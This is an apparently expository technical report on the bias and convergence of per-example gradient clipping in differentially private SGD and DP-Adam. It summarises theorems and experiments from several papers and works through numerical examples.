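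Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, extend this interpretation to convex generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. In these models, the loss on an example with features v depends on the parameters θ only through the weighted sum θ·v. If the loss is f(θ·v), its gradient is f′(θ·v)·v, which lies along v, so clipping it to norm C only limits the slope f′ to between −C/‖v‖ and C/‖v‖.

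The corresponding loss equals f wherever the slope is within these limits and continues as a straight line beyond them. It is still convex because its slope never decreases. For any threshold, clipped training on such a model therefore minimises a convex function, and Song and colleagues prove that private gradient descent approaches its minimum. If C is at least the largest possible gradient norm, that function is the original loss.

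For smaller C, the new minimum can be a bad one. Their example is a logistic regression with one feature and labels +1 and −1. Two thirds of the examples have feature ½ and label +1, and the other third have feature 1 and label −1. The loss is log(1 + e^(−yθv)), where y is the label, and its optimum is θ = 0. There the gradients have length ¼ for the larger group and ½ for the smaller one, so the two groups balance. With C below ¼, clipping gives them all the same length, the larger group outweighs the smaller, and θ rises. It stops at

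```
θ = 2·log(1/C − 1)
```

For C = 0.1, this gives θ = 4.39. The model then assigns the correct label a probability of 1.2% on examples labelled −1, compared with 50% at θ = 0, and the average loss rises from 0.69 to 1.54. Song and colleagues prove that the excess loss stays at least proportional to log(1/C) however large the dataset. If C were at least the true bound on the gradient norm, the excess loss would shrink in proportion to 1/N.

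If an example's gradient does not lie along one fixed line, its clipped gradient may not be the gradient of any loss. This happens in softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to three or more classes. The model has a separate block of parameters for each class, and clipping scales all the blocks of an example's gradient by the same factor. Suppose there are three classes, class 1 is correct, and the gradient is clipped to norm C. The clipped block for class 1 has length 0.82C if classes 2 and 3 are equally probable, and close to 0.71C if nearly all of the remaining probability is on one of them. Changing the score of class 2 therefore changes the block for class 1. Changing the score of class 1 does not change the blocks for classes 2 and 3, because it scales both of their probabilities by the same factor. If the clipped gradient were the gradient of a loss, the effect of class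 2's score on the class 1 block would equal the effect of class 1's score on the class 2 block.

If the clipped gradient were the gradient of some smooth function, these two effects would have to match, because mixed second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. Song and colleagues prove that no function that is differentiable almost everywhere, apart from some contrived ones, has the clipped softmax gradient as its gradient, even if each class's block is clipped separately. They draw the same conclusion for neural networks with the usual activation functions. Clipped training of a network can still have fixed points and may well reduce the original loss in practice, but there is in general no alternative loss that it minimises.

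### When gradients are symmetric

At an optimum, the true average gradient is zero. If the per-example gradients there come in opposite pairs, clipping shortens both gradients in a pair equally, so they still cancel and the optimum remains a fixed point. In the example with −3, −3 and 9, the gradients at the optimum are 4, 4 and −8, which do not form opposite pairs.

Chen and colleagues prove a version of this that also applies away from the optimum. Write each per-example gradient as ḡ + d, where ḡ is the true average and d is the example's deviation from it. The theorem assumes that the deviations are symmetric, meaning that d is exactly as likely as −d. (Symmetry is in fact necessary only for deviations longer than C/4.) Then

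```
average of ⟨ḡ, clip(ḡ + d)⟩  ≥  P(‖d‖ < C/4) · ‖ḡ‖ · min(‖ḡ‖, ¾C)
```

The left side is the inner product of the true average and the clipped average. When it is positive, the angle between them is less than 90°, and a small enough step still lowers the loss.

The proof takes the deviations in pairs. Consider the two gradients ḡ + d and ḡ − d.

- If both are shorter than C, clipping leaves them alone and their average is ḡ.
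- If both are longer than C, clipping gives them the same length, and geometry ensures that two such vectors never add up to one that points against ḡ.
- If only one is longer than C, it is the one that leans more towards ḡ. The shorter one may point against ḡ, but it is too short to outweigh the other.

The constants ¼ and ¾ come from the first case. If ḡ has norm at most ¾C and the deviation has norm less than ¼C, neither gradient's norm can exceed C.

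Clipping can change the direction of the average gradient even when the deviations from it are symmetric. Suppose ḡ = (1, 0), C = 1, and the deviations are d = (2, 2) and −d. The two gradients are (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and after clipping they average (0.19, −0.17), which is shorter than ḡ and 41° away from it. Clipping preserves the direction exactly if the deviations are equally likely in all directions, but progress can still be slow. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues set C = 1, gave ḡ a length of 10 and added a normal deviation with standard deviation 1 to every coordinate. The inner product of ḡ and the average clipped gradient was 10 with one coordinate and 0.995 with 10,000.

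To prove convergence from the inequality, Chen and colleagues assume a smooth loss and show that the left side, averaged over T steps with a learning rate of 1/√T, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The true gradient must then go to zero, provided the probability on the right stays above some positive level. If the deviations are not symmetric, the bound has an extra term for their distance from a symmetric distribution. *Balancing Utility and Privacy* (2025) compares this bound with later ones based on the gradient spread.

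The probability that a deviation is shorter than C/4 can be zero. With the numbers −3 and 3, the deviations are 3 and −3 at every x, so they are symmetric, but neither is shorter than C/4 = 0.25. The theorem then guarantees only that the inner product is not negative, and for x between −2 and 2 it is exactly zero. Symmetry therefore prevents the clipped average from leading training in the wrong direction, but training can still stall.

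Some asymmetric gradient distributions are harmless. If long deviations occur mostly on the same side as ḡ, the clipped average has a larger component along ḡ than it would under a symmetric distribution. The same can be true of a mixture. If a network already classifies most examples well and their gradients scatter symmetrically around zero, those gradients cancel after clipping and the remaining examples determine the direction. Chen and colleagues prove that the clipped average does not oppose the true one if the gradients form several round clusters and the centre of each cluster points within 90° of the true average.

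Asymmetry also causes bias in simpler private calculations, such as estimating the mean of a list of numbers, where the standard method also clips and adds noise. In *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation*, Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues (2023) prove that no private mean estimator can have low bias, low error and strong privacy at once for all distributions of bounded variance. When δ is very small, halving the permitted bias quadruples the squared error due to privacy. For symmetric distributions, they construct a private estimator with no bias, although it needs δ above zero. The tradeoff is therefore not specific to one clipping rule, although their theorems cover a single estimate and not a whole training run.

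### How symmetric are real gradients?

Chen and colleagues checked whether per-example gradients were distributed symmetrically in two small convolutional networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, with C = 1 and σ = 1.1. They couldn't check symmetry directly in many thousands of dimensions, so they plotted projections of the gradients onto random planes. The projections were lopsided before training and became more symmetric over the epochs. On MNIST, all eight looked roughly symmetric after epoch 9. Histograms of the cosine of the angle between each example's gradient and the true average were also roughly symmetric around zero.

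The projection plots are limited evidence that the gradients are symmetric. A distribution is symmetric if all its projections are, but eight plots are a small sample. Each random projection also adds up thousands of coordinates, and such sums tend to look bell-shaped even when the original data are skewed. The cosines are harder to interpret because the theorem requires symmetry around the true average gradient, not around zero. Where clipping shortens every gradient to length C, the component of the clipped average along the true average equals C times the mean cosine. If the cosines were exactly symmetric around zero, that component would be zero and training would make no progress. The networks did learn, so either the symmetry was imperfect or clipping left many gradients unchanged.

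The theorem's guarantee also depends on the probability that a deviation is shorter than C/4. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues found no deviations that short, so the guaranteed progress for the actual gradients was zero. They reply that the most common deviation was not much longer than C/4, that other constants could replace ¼ and ¾, and that the analysis could use a nearby symmetric distribution with shorter deviations, which would introduce some bias. The bound is also loose. In one dimension, with normal deviations of standard deviation 1 and C = 1, the inner product was 0.612 for a true gradient of length 1, while the theorem guarantees only 0.148. Chen and colleagues suspect that the real gradients are a mixture of roughly symmetric groups, one of them centred near zero, but say this may not be the complete explanation either.

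The theorem does not cover cases where a minority of long gradients opposes a majority of short ones, as in the example with −3, −3 and 9. Esipova and colleagues' rare 8s may be such a minority. The plots also cover only two image datasets and one kind of network. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a threshold of about 10 worked best for recurrent language models, compared with about 1 for their image networks. They take this as a sign that gradients may be less symmetric in some models.

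## How far from the optimum does clipping leave the model?

In the example with the numbers −3, −3 and 9, clipping at C = 1 stopped training 3.5 away from the optimum, while clipping at C = 8 caused no error. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) proved in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* that, for every smooth loss and every threshold, clipped training with small enough steps reaches a point where the true average gradient has length at most about min(s, s²/C). Here s is the gradient spread. For some datasets the gradient gets no smaller than this. In the example, s is 5.7 and the true gradient at the fixed point for C = 1 has length 3.5.

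Error here means the norm of the true gradient, because nobody knows how far a neural network's parameters are from the best ones. The true gradient is zero at an optimum, but it can also be zero elsewhere, so a small gradient does not guarantee a low loss.

### When the gradient is exact

Suppose first that there is no sampling noise and each step clips the exact average gradient. Clipping shortens the step without changing its direction, so it can only slow convergence. Full-batch DP-SGD is a different case, because it still clips each example's gradient.

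How much time depends on smoothness. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance that the parameters move, so that a short enough step downhill always lowers the loss. Koloskova and colleagues use a looser version, in which the limit is L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖ and can therefore be higher where the gradient ∇f is long. For T steps with a learning rate η of at most 1/(9(L₀ + C·L₁)), they prove

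```
average of ‖∇f‖ over the T steps  ≤  const · ( √(F₀/(ηT)) + F₀/(ηTC) )
```

F₀ is the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss, and "const" is a fixed number. The first term is the usual one for gradient descent without clipping. The second comes from clipping and equals the square of the first, divided by C. Once the first term falls below C, the second is smaller than the first, so clipping at most doubles the bound. A threshold above the gradient length that training aims for therefore worsens the bound by only a constant factor.

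The one-parameter loss ½x² illustrates which part of training takes the most steps. Training starts at x = 10 with η = 0.1 and stops when the gradient, which equals x, reaches 0.01.

| C | Steps with clipping | Steps after clipping ends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | 0 | 66 | 66 |
| 1 | 90 | 44 | 134 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 22 | 1,012 |

A clipped step moves the model a fixed distance ηC, whereas an unclipped one covers a tenth of the remaining distance. The delay is large here because plain gradient descent is very fast on strongly convex losses like this one. Koloskova and colleagues prove that, for such losses, clipping adds a number of steps that depends on the starting distance and on C, but not on the target accuracy.

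They also tried this on w1a, a small standard dataset for binary classification, using logistic regression, exact gradients and a learning rate of 10. When the target was a gradient of 0.001, every threshold they tried from 0.1 to 0.001 worked reasonably well, but 0.0001 was too small. For the easier target of 0.01, a threshold of 0.001 was a poor choice.

With the learning rate tuned separately for each threshold, the fastest rate was 16 without clipping, 133 for C = 0.1, 233 for C = 0.01 and 1,842 for C = 0.001. The plot's legend and the main text both show the best rate rising as C falls, but the plot's caption mistakenly states the opposite. A higher learning rate makes up for much of the gradient length that clipping removes, as expected when the clipped gradient's direction is right.

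### When the gradient is noisy

Now let each step use the gradient of one randomly drawn example. Koloskova and colleagues assume only that the root mean square distance of these gradients from the true one is at most s, wherever the parameters are. With the same condition on η, the bound becomes

```
smallest expected ‖∇f‖ in T steps  ≤  const · ( min(s, s²/C)

+ s·√(η(L₀ + C·L₁))

+ √(F₀/(ηT)) + F₀/(ηTC) )
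```

The last two terms also appear in the exact case, and they vanish as T grows. The second comes from random sampling and shrinks with the learning rate, so a long run with small steps makes it negligible. The first term comes from clipping bias and contains neither η nor T.

The bound for ordinary SGD has only the sampling term and the first of the two progress terms, so a small enough η and a large enough T bring the gradient arbitrarily close to zero.

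### A dataset for every threshold

Koloskova and colleagues construct problems on which clipped training does stop that far from the optimum, so the bound is not just the result of a weak proof.

Suppose a share p of a large set of numbers equals −a and the rest equal 0, and the loss on the number a_i is ½(x − a_i)². The gradient is x + a on the rare numbers and x on the others. For gradients with standard deviation s = 1, the example uses a = 4 and p(1 − p) = 1/16, so p is about 0.067. The optimum is the mean of the numbers, about x = −0.268.

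At the fixed point, clipping leaves the common gradients alone and cuts the rare ones to C. The clipped average is zero when

```
0.933·x + 0.067·C = 0,   so   x = −0.072·C

true gradient there  =  x + 0.268  =  0.268 − 0.072·C
```

The remaining gradient is 0.124 for C = 2, 0.196 for C = 1, and almost 0.268 for C close to zero. The theorem guarantees that it is at least s/12, or 0.083, for every C up to 2s.

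The same formula holds for larger thresholds up to C = 3.73, where it reaches zero. From there on, clipping causes no bias on this dataset, so the lower bound for large C needs a different dataset for each threshold. The construction keeps s = 1 but sets a = 2C, so the rare numbers become rarer and lie further out as C grows.

| C | Position of the rare numbers | Their share | True gradient at the fixed point |
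|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | 6.7% | 0.124 |
| 5 | −10 | 1.0% | 0.050 |
| 10 | −20 | 0.25% | 0.025 |
| 20 | −40 | 0.063% | 0.0125 |

The remainder is very close to s²/(4C), and the theorem guarantees s²/(6C). The paper gives the second theorem's condition as C ≤ 2s, which must be a misprint for C ≥ 2s. With a = 2C, the proof's requirement that p(1 − p) = s²/a² ≤ 1/16 holds only if C ≥ 2s. If C < s, no such dataset exists, because p(1 − p) cannot exceed ¼.

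### Where s and s²/C come from

The proof of the upper bound treats small and large thresholds separately.

Suppose C is at most 4s and the true gradient is longer than 6s. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one ninth of the examples have gradients more than 3s away from the true gradient. Each of the others contributes at least C/4 in the true gradient's direction after clipping, and each of the distant ones contributes at least −C. The average contribution is therefore at least 8/9 · C/4 − C/9 = C/9, so a small step still lowers the loss. The argument fails once the true gradient is shorter than 6s, because the spread of the per-example gradients can then outweigh it, so the guarantee for small thresholds only brings the gradient's length down to a multiple of s.

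For C of at least 4s, training makes steady progress as long as the true gradient is longer than C/2. Below that length, clipping affects only examples whose gradient is more than C/2 away from the true one, and by Chebyshev's inequality these make up at most a fraction 4s²/C² of the data. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the clipping bias is at most about 2.8·s²/C, plus a term small enough to be offset by the remaining progress.

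A shorter argument gives a better constant. If an example's gradient lies at distance d from a true gradient of norm at most C/2, clipping removes at most d − C/2 from it, which is at most d²/(2C). The average of d² is at most s², so the bias is at most s²/(2C). At a fixed point the true gradient has the same norm as the bias, so for C ≥ 4s its norm is at most s²/(2C). On the worst datasets it is about s²/(4C).

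### Batches and privacy noise

For DP-SGD, let n be the typical length of the noise vector in the averaged gradient, which is √d·σC/B for d parameters. In the main text of the paper, the resulting bound mixes squared and unsquared terms, and the version in the appendix has the noise level under a root sign where it belongs outside. Carrying the derivation through gives

```
const · ( min(s, s²/C) + √(ηL)·s/√B + √(ηL)·n + ηL·n²/C
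          + √(F₀/(ηT)) + F₀/(ηTC) )
```

where L is L₀ plus L₁ times the longest true gradient met in training. The derivation uses batches of fixed size, and Poisson sampling adds a little variance to the second term.

A larger batch shrinks the sampling term and the noise, but not the first term. Batch sampling and noise don't move the fixed points, so the lower bounds also hold for DP-SGD.

Both noise terms are proportional to C. For thresholds above s, doubling C halves the possible bias and doubles the noise.

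More training does not remove the noise at a fixed privacy budget. With the best choice of η, the third and fifth terms are both proportional to √n/T^¼. Keeping ε constant at a given sampling rate requires σ to grow roughly as √T, and n grows with it, which cancels the gain from the extra steps. DP-SGD therefore has two floors, one from clipping and one from noise, and changing C lowers one while raising the other.

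### What the bound means for one training run

Koloskova and colleagues ran clipped SGD without privacy noise on two problems. The first was logistic regression on w1a with single examples as batches, thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01, and a million steps. The second was an artificial loss with 100 parameters, thresholds of 0.1 and 1, and ten million steps. Its gradient was 0.1x + ξ, where each coordinate of ξ is a fresh draw from a chi-squared distribution, which is strongly skewed. On both problems, lowering the learning rate led to a smaller final gradient without clipping but not with it. Runs with the same ηC followed nearly the same curve, and clipped SGD did not quite match plain SGD on either problem.

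The experiments confirm that there is a floor, but they don't show that it is near the worst case. In the chi-squared problem each coordinate has variance 2, so s is √200, or about 14.1. Both thresholds are far below that, so the limit is of order s, and the worst dataset with this spread would leave a gradient of at least 1.2. The actual floor is lower. Clipping at these thresholds affects practically every gradient, so the fixed point is where the average gradient direction is zero, and a numerical calculation puts the true gradient there at about 0.2. The floor is low even though every coordinate is strongly skewed, because clipping depends only on the gradient's total length, which one coordinate out of 100 independent ones barely affects.

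Two datasets with the same s and the same C can have very different errors, so these two numbers don't determine the error of a particular run. The upper bound guarantees that the error is not much worse than min(s, s²/C), for the best of the T steps and on average over runs. The lower bound shows that no better guarantee is possible from s alone, because at least one dataset reaches this error. That dataset has a small group of examples far out on one side. A real dataset may not resemble it, and if its gradients are symmetric around their average, as in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, the bias may be harmless.

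A further assumption about the data can rule out the bad datasets. Later work has mostly looked for assumptions of this kind.

### When no example is far from the average

The bias vanishes if no per-example gradient is ever more than some distance b from the true one, and C is larger than b. Near an optimum every gradient is then shorter than C, and clipping does nothing. Mukherjee and Liu (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping*, turn this into a theorem about single runs. They first show that

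```
⟨∇f, clipped average⟩  ≥  (1 − b/C) · min(‖∇f‖², C·‖∇f‖)
```

No per-example gradient is longer than ‖∇f‖ + b, so when clipping shortens one, it removes at most ‖∇f‖ + b − C. If C > b, this is less than ‖∇f‖, so the clipped average still has a positive component along ∇f. At C = 2b, that component is at least half the length of ∇f clipped to C.

If the learning rates also decay so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, the true gradient converges to zero with probability one despite the Gaussian noise. The same holds with heavy-ball or Nesterov momentum. The best rate Mukherjee and Liu prove for the smallest gradient norm over T steps is slightly slower than T^(−¼).

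The condition C > b fits the examples exactly. In the dataset with 6.7% of the numbers at −4, the rare gradients lie 3.73 from the average, which is also the threshold at which the error disappears. For −3, −3 and 9, the largest distance is 8, and the error again disappears at that threshold.

In private training, meeting the condition can require a lot of noise, because the noise is proportional to C and a single outlier can determine b. If all gradients but one lie within 1 of the average and the last lies 100 away, the condition requires a hundred times as much noise as the rest of the data would need. The result also describes a run of infinitely many steps, which has no finite ε if the noise multiplier is fixed. Mukherjee and Liu say that their analysis does not depend on the link to differential privacy, and they name relaxing the assumption on b as future work.

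### When the model can fit every example

Large networks often have more parameters than training examples and can reach almost zero loss on every example. Each example's gradient then goes to zero along with the average. *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (Lobanov and Koloskova, 2026) expresses this as the condition that the mean squared length of the per-example gradients is everywhere at most ρ times the squared length of the true gradient. The spread is then at most √(ρ − 1) times the length of the true gradient, instead of a constant s, and it disappears as training converges.

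For batches of at least 72(ρ − 1) examples, there is a proof of the same kind of bound as for exact gradients, for any clipping threshold and with no bias term. In a batch of that size, the average gradient typically differs from the true gradient by at most 12% of the true gradient's length, so clipping the average is almost the same as clipping the true gradient.

But their algorithm clips the average of the batch, while DP-SGD clips each example's gradient. For convex losses, this difference does not matter if one setting of the parameters minimises the loss on every example. Each example's gradient step then points towards that setting, or at least not away from it. Clipping can shorten these steps but not reverse them, so they cannot cancel out until every example's loss is at its minimum.

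Without convexity the result does not carry over. Take three examples with losses sin x, sin x and −8·sin x. The average loss is −2·sin x, with a minimum at x = 1.57, and the condition holds with ρ = 5.5. At x = 0 the gradients are 1, 1 and −8. Clipping each to C = 1 gives 1, 1 and −1, so x falls, away from the minimum. It stops at x = −1.05, where the gradients are ½, ½ and −4 and the clipped ones cancel. The average loss has risen from 0 to 1.73. Clipping the average of a batch of 324 or more would have sent x the right way. (No value of x suits all three examples, so this is not a model that fits its data perfectly, but it meets the condition of the theorem.)

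Lobanov and Koloskova also estimated ρ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 over 100 passes through the data, at several learning rates. They chose a batch size of 128 because it exceeds their largest estimate, 106, and found that clipped SGD did better than plain SGD after tuning both. The theorem requires a batch size of about 7,600, so clipping can work well with much smaller batches than the proof covers.

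An estimated ρ of 106 means that the gradient spread s was about ten times the length of the true gradient. For small thresholds, the proof of the general bound gives no guarantee below 6s. The true gradient of a network in this state is already shorter than that, so the bound holds but gives no useful information.

### Heavy tails

Everything so far assumes a finite spread s. In language-model training, a few gradients can be so large that their variance is better treated as infinite (a heavy tail). Clipping helps in this case, because without it one extreme gradient can ruin a run and the theorems for plain SGD become much weaker.

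In *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025, published at AISTATS 2026), Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues study DP-SGD with a fixed clipping threshold C. They assume that the average of ‖g_i − ∇f‖^α is finite for some α between 1 and 2, where α = 2 is the usual finite-variance assumption. For any fixed C, DP-SGD approaches a neighbourhood of the optimum at a rate of about 1/√K, where K is the number of steps. The earlier rate, for reaching the optimum itself, was K^(−(α−1)/α), or K^(−⅓) for α = 1.5. Their bound holds with high probability for a single run, not just on average over many runs, which is useful to someone who can train only once.

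The faster rate is therefore convergence to a worse point. Reaching the optimum requires a threshold that grows with the number of steps K, roughly as s·(K/ln(K/β))^(1/α), where β is the accepted probability of failure. For 10,000 steps, β = 0.01 and α = 2, that is about 27 times s, up to a constant. The privacy noise would grow by the same factor. Vatan Khah and colleagues instead propose choosing C to balance the neighbourhood caused by clipping against the one caused by the noise. Their result covers convex and non-convex losses and is the first of its kind for a fixed threshold, but it does not remove the bias.

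Per-example clipping can be useful even when privacy is not a concern. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) use it only to handle heavy tails, and prove that it reaches the best possible rate on non-convex problems. They clip the k-th example in the batch at a threshold proportional to k^(1/p), where p corresponds to α. Later examples therefore have looser thresholds, which lets the bias fall as the batch size B grows. The remaining squared gradient is at most 8M²/B^(2(p−1)/p), or 8M²/B when p = 2, where M bounds the p-th moment of the gradient lengths.

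In DP-SGD, a batch of gradients clipped at a fixed threshold does not have this property. Copying the rule would mean scaling the noise to the largest threshold in the batch, which is ten times the first threshold when p = 2 and the batch has 100 examples.

Their experiments are encouraging for per-example clipping. On an artificial quadratic problem with heavy-tailed noise and untuned settings, it did better than either clipping or normalising the batch-average gradient. It also beat plain SGD and ordinary clipping, all with momentum, when training AlexNet on CIFAR-100, even after counting the extra computing time. For a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, they clipped the gradients of small groups of examples rather than single examples, and this could do better than clipping once after summing over the groups. However, the quadratic problem has symmetric noise, so it tests only the reduction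 in variance, not the bias.

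## What happens when the clipping threshold becomes very small?

Once the threshold C is smaller than every per-example gradient norm, lowering it further only shortens DP-SGD's steps. Raising the learning rate makes up for this, but it does not restore the direction of the true gradient or reduce the noise relative to the signal.

### The limit

If C is shorter than every per-example gradient, clipping gives each of them length exactly C. The clipped gradient is then C·u_i, where u_i = g_i/‖g_i‖ has length 1 and points the same way as g_i. The noise is proportional to C too, so C becomes a common factor of the whole update:

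```
θ_new = θ − ηC · ( (1/B) · Σ_{i in S} u_i  +  (σ/B)·z )
```

C now matters only through the product ηC. Halving C and doubling η gives the same step with the same noise, and ε stays the same because it does not depend on C. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Automatic Clipping* that this also holds with momentum, but that weight decay has to be adjusted. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero by ηλθ per step, where λ sets its strength. This pull does not depend on C, so λ must halve when η doubles.

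The equivalence holds only for gradients that clipping shortens. A gradient shorter than both the old and the new threshold keeps its length, so doubling η doubles its effect. With C = 0.1, Bu and colleagues found that clipping shortened every gradient at every step when they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write text from tables. In three sentence-classification tasks, it shortened an average of only 20% to 60% of gradients.

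In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) build the rescaling into the algorithm. They divide each clipped gradient by C and add noise without the factor C. Their η corresponds to ηC in this report, so the threshold no longer sets the scale of the update.

### Slow steps and bouncing

The average of unit vectors has length at most 1, so with η unchanged, each step moves the parameters by at most ηC, apart from noise and the small effect of a varying batch size.

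This example uses the loss ½x² again, now starting from x = 10.05, with exact gradients and no noise. With η = 0.1 and C = 0.01, each step reduces x by 0.001. The table gives the number of steps until the gradient falls to 0.01.

| Threshold | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| no clipping | 0.1 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,040 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 502 |
| 0.01 | 10 | never |
| 0.01 | 10 for 100 steps, then 1 | 104 |

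Raising η to 10 makes each clipped step 0.1 long, so x reaches 0.05 after 100 steps. The gradient there is 0.05, still five times C, so the next step takes x to −0.05, and x then alternates between these two points forever. Unclipped steps would shrink with the gradient, but clipped steps start to shrink only within 0.01 of the optimum, and x never lands there. If it did, η = 10 would multiply x by −9 at each step and push it back out.

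The learning rate therefore has to be high at first, to cover the distance, and low at the end, to let x settle. The run in the last row of the table cuts it once. For this loss, the convergence theorem of Koloskova and colleagues limits η to 1/9 however small C is, so it covers the slow run but not the fast one. The bounce may also be why *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that training can become less stable when C is very small and η correspondingly large.

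How large should ηC be? Extending the convergence proof by Chen and colleagues to any constant η, and including the privacy noise, gives a bound for a run of T steps:

```
average of ⟨∇f, ū⟩  ≤  F₀/(ηC·T)  +  ½·L·ηC·(1 + dσ²/B²)
```

Here ū is the average of the unit gradients over the dataset, F₀ is the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss, L is the smoothness constant and d is the number of parameters. η and C appear only as the product ηC. The first term is large when ηC is small, because the model does not get far enough, and the second is large when ηC is large, because the model overshoots. The best constant ηC falls in proportion to 1/√T, and it falls further when σ is large. If noise dominates, it is proportional to 1/σ, which for a fixed number of steps makes it proportional to ε. Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) derive the same scaling in *Adaptive Methods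 Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* by approximating training with a random process in continuous time. Someone who cuts ε to a quarter should therefore expect to cut DP-SGD's learning rate to about a quarter.

### When the examples disagree

The bounce is worst when all the gradients point the same way, as they do in a problem with a single loss. Suppose instead that there are many examples with losses ½(x − a_i)², where the a_i are spread evenly from −1 to 1. At a point x in that range, a fraction (1 + x)/2 of the unit gradients equal +1 and the rest equal −1, so their average is x. With ηC = 0.1, the average step is 0.1x, the same as for unclipped gradient descent with η = 0.1. The steps shrink near the optimum because more of the unit gradients cancel.

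Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues use a general version of this effect. If the per-example gradients scatter around the true gradient ∇f like a normal distribution with equal variance in every coordinate, and there are at least about 10,000 coordinates, then

```
average unit gradient  ≈  ∇f / s
```

where s is the gradient spread. DP-SGD with a tiny threshold then behaves, on average, like ordinary gradient descent with learning rate ηC/s. The formula agrees with the simulation by Chen and colleagues in which ∇f had length 10 and s was 100. It predicts an inner product of 1, and they measured 0.995. It depends on the scatter being symmetric, so it has nothing to say about the lopsided datasets on which clipping does the most harm.

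The random part of each step does not shrink, even where the average step does. *Normalized/Clipped SGD with Perturbation for Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization (2022)* reports that, without privacy noise, the training loss fluctuates more for SGD whose steps are nearly all the same length than for SGD clipped at C = 1.

Lowering η or averaging the parameters over recent steps reduces these fluctuations. In the bouncing example, the average of 0.05 and −0.05 is the optimum. De and colleagues saw no benefit from lowering η during training and kept it constant, but averaging the parameters raised their validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 from 78.4% to 79.7%. Averaging uses only parameter values that the privacy analysis already treats as public, so it doesn't increase the privacy loss.

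### What a higher learning rate leaves alone

Once C is below the length of the shortest gradient, lowering it further shrinks every clipped gradient by the same factor, so the direction of their average stops changing. The three gradients used earlier, (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −2), have lengths 5, 0.6 and 2, so the direction of their average stops changing once C is below 0.6.

| C | Clipped average | Angle to the true average |
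|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1.2, 0.667) | 0° |
| 4 | (1, 0.4) | 7° |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.133) | 20° |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.133) | 42° |
| 1 | (0.4, −0.067) | 39° |
| 0.6 | (0.32, −0.04) | 36° |
| 0.06 | (0.032, −0.004) | 36° |

The angle is largest at C = 2, not at the smallest threshold. As C falls from 5 to 2, clipping shortens only the longest gradient, so the other two have more influence on the average's direction. Below 2, clipping also shortens (0, −2), which reduces its downward pull on the average. A smaller threshold can therefore give a better direction than a moderate one, but it does not always do so.

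The final error also levels off as C shrinks. In the example with the numbers −3, −3 and 9, lowering C from 1 toward zero moves the fixed point only from −2.5 toward −3.

As C falls, the flat stretches where opposing clipped gradients cancel get wider. For the numbers −3 and 3, the flat stretch runs from −2 to 2 at C = 1 and approaches the whole gap between the two numbers as C approaches zero. Training can then stall at x = 2.9, where the loss is 8.7, compared with 4.5 at the optimum. The average clipped gradient there is zero, so raising the learning rate leaves the average step at zero. Bu and colleagues show the same effect in a logistic regression and call it the "lazy region".

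The signal-to-noise ratio also stops improving. Suppose a model has a million parameters, B = 4,096 and σ = 1, and the per-example gradients, each scaled to length 1, have an average of length 0.3. In one step, the signal then has length 0.3C and the noise vector has length √d·σC/B = 1,000C/4,096, or about 0.24C. (The random choice of batch adds only about 0.016C.) The ratio is 1.23 at both C = 0.1 and C = 0.0001. De and colleagues describe the same behavior in their rescaled update, whose bias and variance each approach a constant as C goes to zero.

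A threshold that is too large worsens the signal-to-noise ratio. If every gradient in this model has length 1, then C = 10 leaves the signal at 0.3 and raises the noise to 2.4. Lowering C to 1 removes the extra noise. After that, only a larger batch or a smaller σ improves the ratio, and at a fixed sampling rate a smaller σ weakens the privacy guarantee.

### Adam

Many people train with Adam instead of plain SGD, above all for language models. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the parameter by

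```
η · m / (√v + γ)
```

where γ is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. DP-Adam is the same rule applied to the clipped and noisy gradient. If C is below every gradient length, m and √v are both proportional to C, so C cancels. Schwabedal, Michel and Riontino (2020), in *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images*, give this derivation and tested it on a network that generates handwritten digits. The images were about equally good at C = 0.1 and C = 1, and worse at C = 100.

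Adam therefore largely removes the slowdown. On the loss ½x² with η = 0.1, it moves x by 0.1 per step for any C while the clipped gradient stays constant, and it reaches the minimum in about 100 steps. It then overshoots, so η still has to decrease.

The cancellation fails when C is so small that γ is no longer negligible in Adam's denominator. *DP-TBART (2023)* describes a private model that generates synthetic tables. On a census dataset, the model's quality stayed level as C fell below 1, where clipping already shortened every gradient, and then collapsed at around C = 10⁻⁵. With σ = 1 and B = 4,096, the noise in each coordinate at that threshold is 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, a quarter of γ. The denominator is mostly γ, so the steps shrink with C again. Dividing the clipped gradient by C before passing it to Adam avoids this.

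Noise causes a separate problem in Adam. It averages to zero in m but not in v, because its square is always positive (Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer, 2023, *DP-AdamBC*). It adds (σC/B)² to every coordinate of v, which at typical settings is much larger than the gradient's contribution. The denominator is then about σC/B for every parameter, so DP-Adam becomes DP-SGD with momentum and a learning rate proportional to ηB/(σC). When Tang and colleagues compared the two on a text-classification task, the training losses were almost the same.

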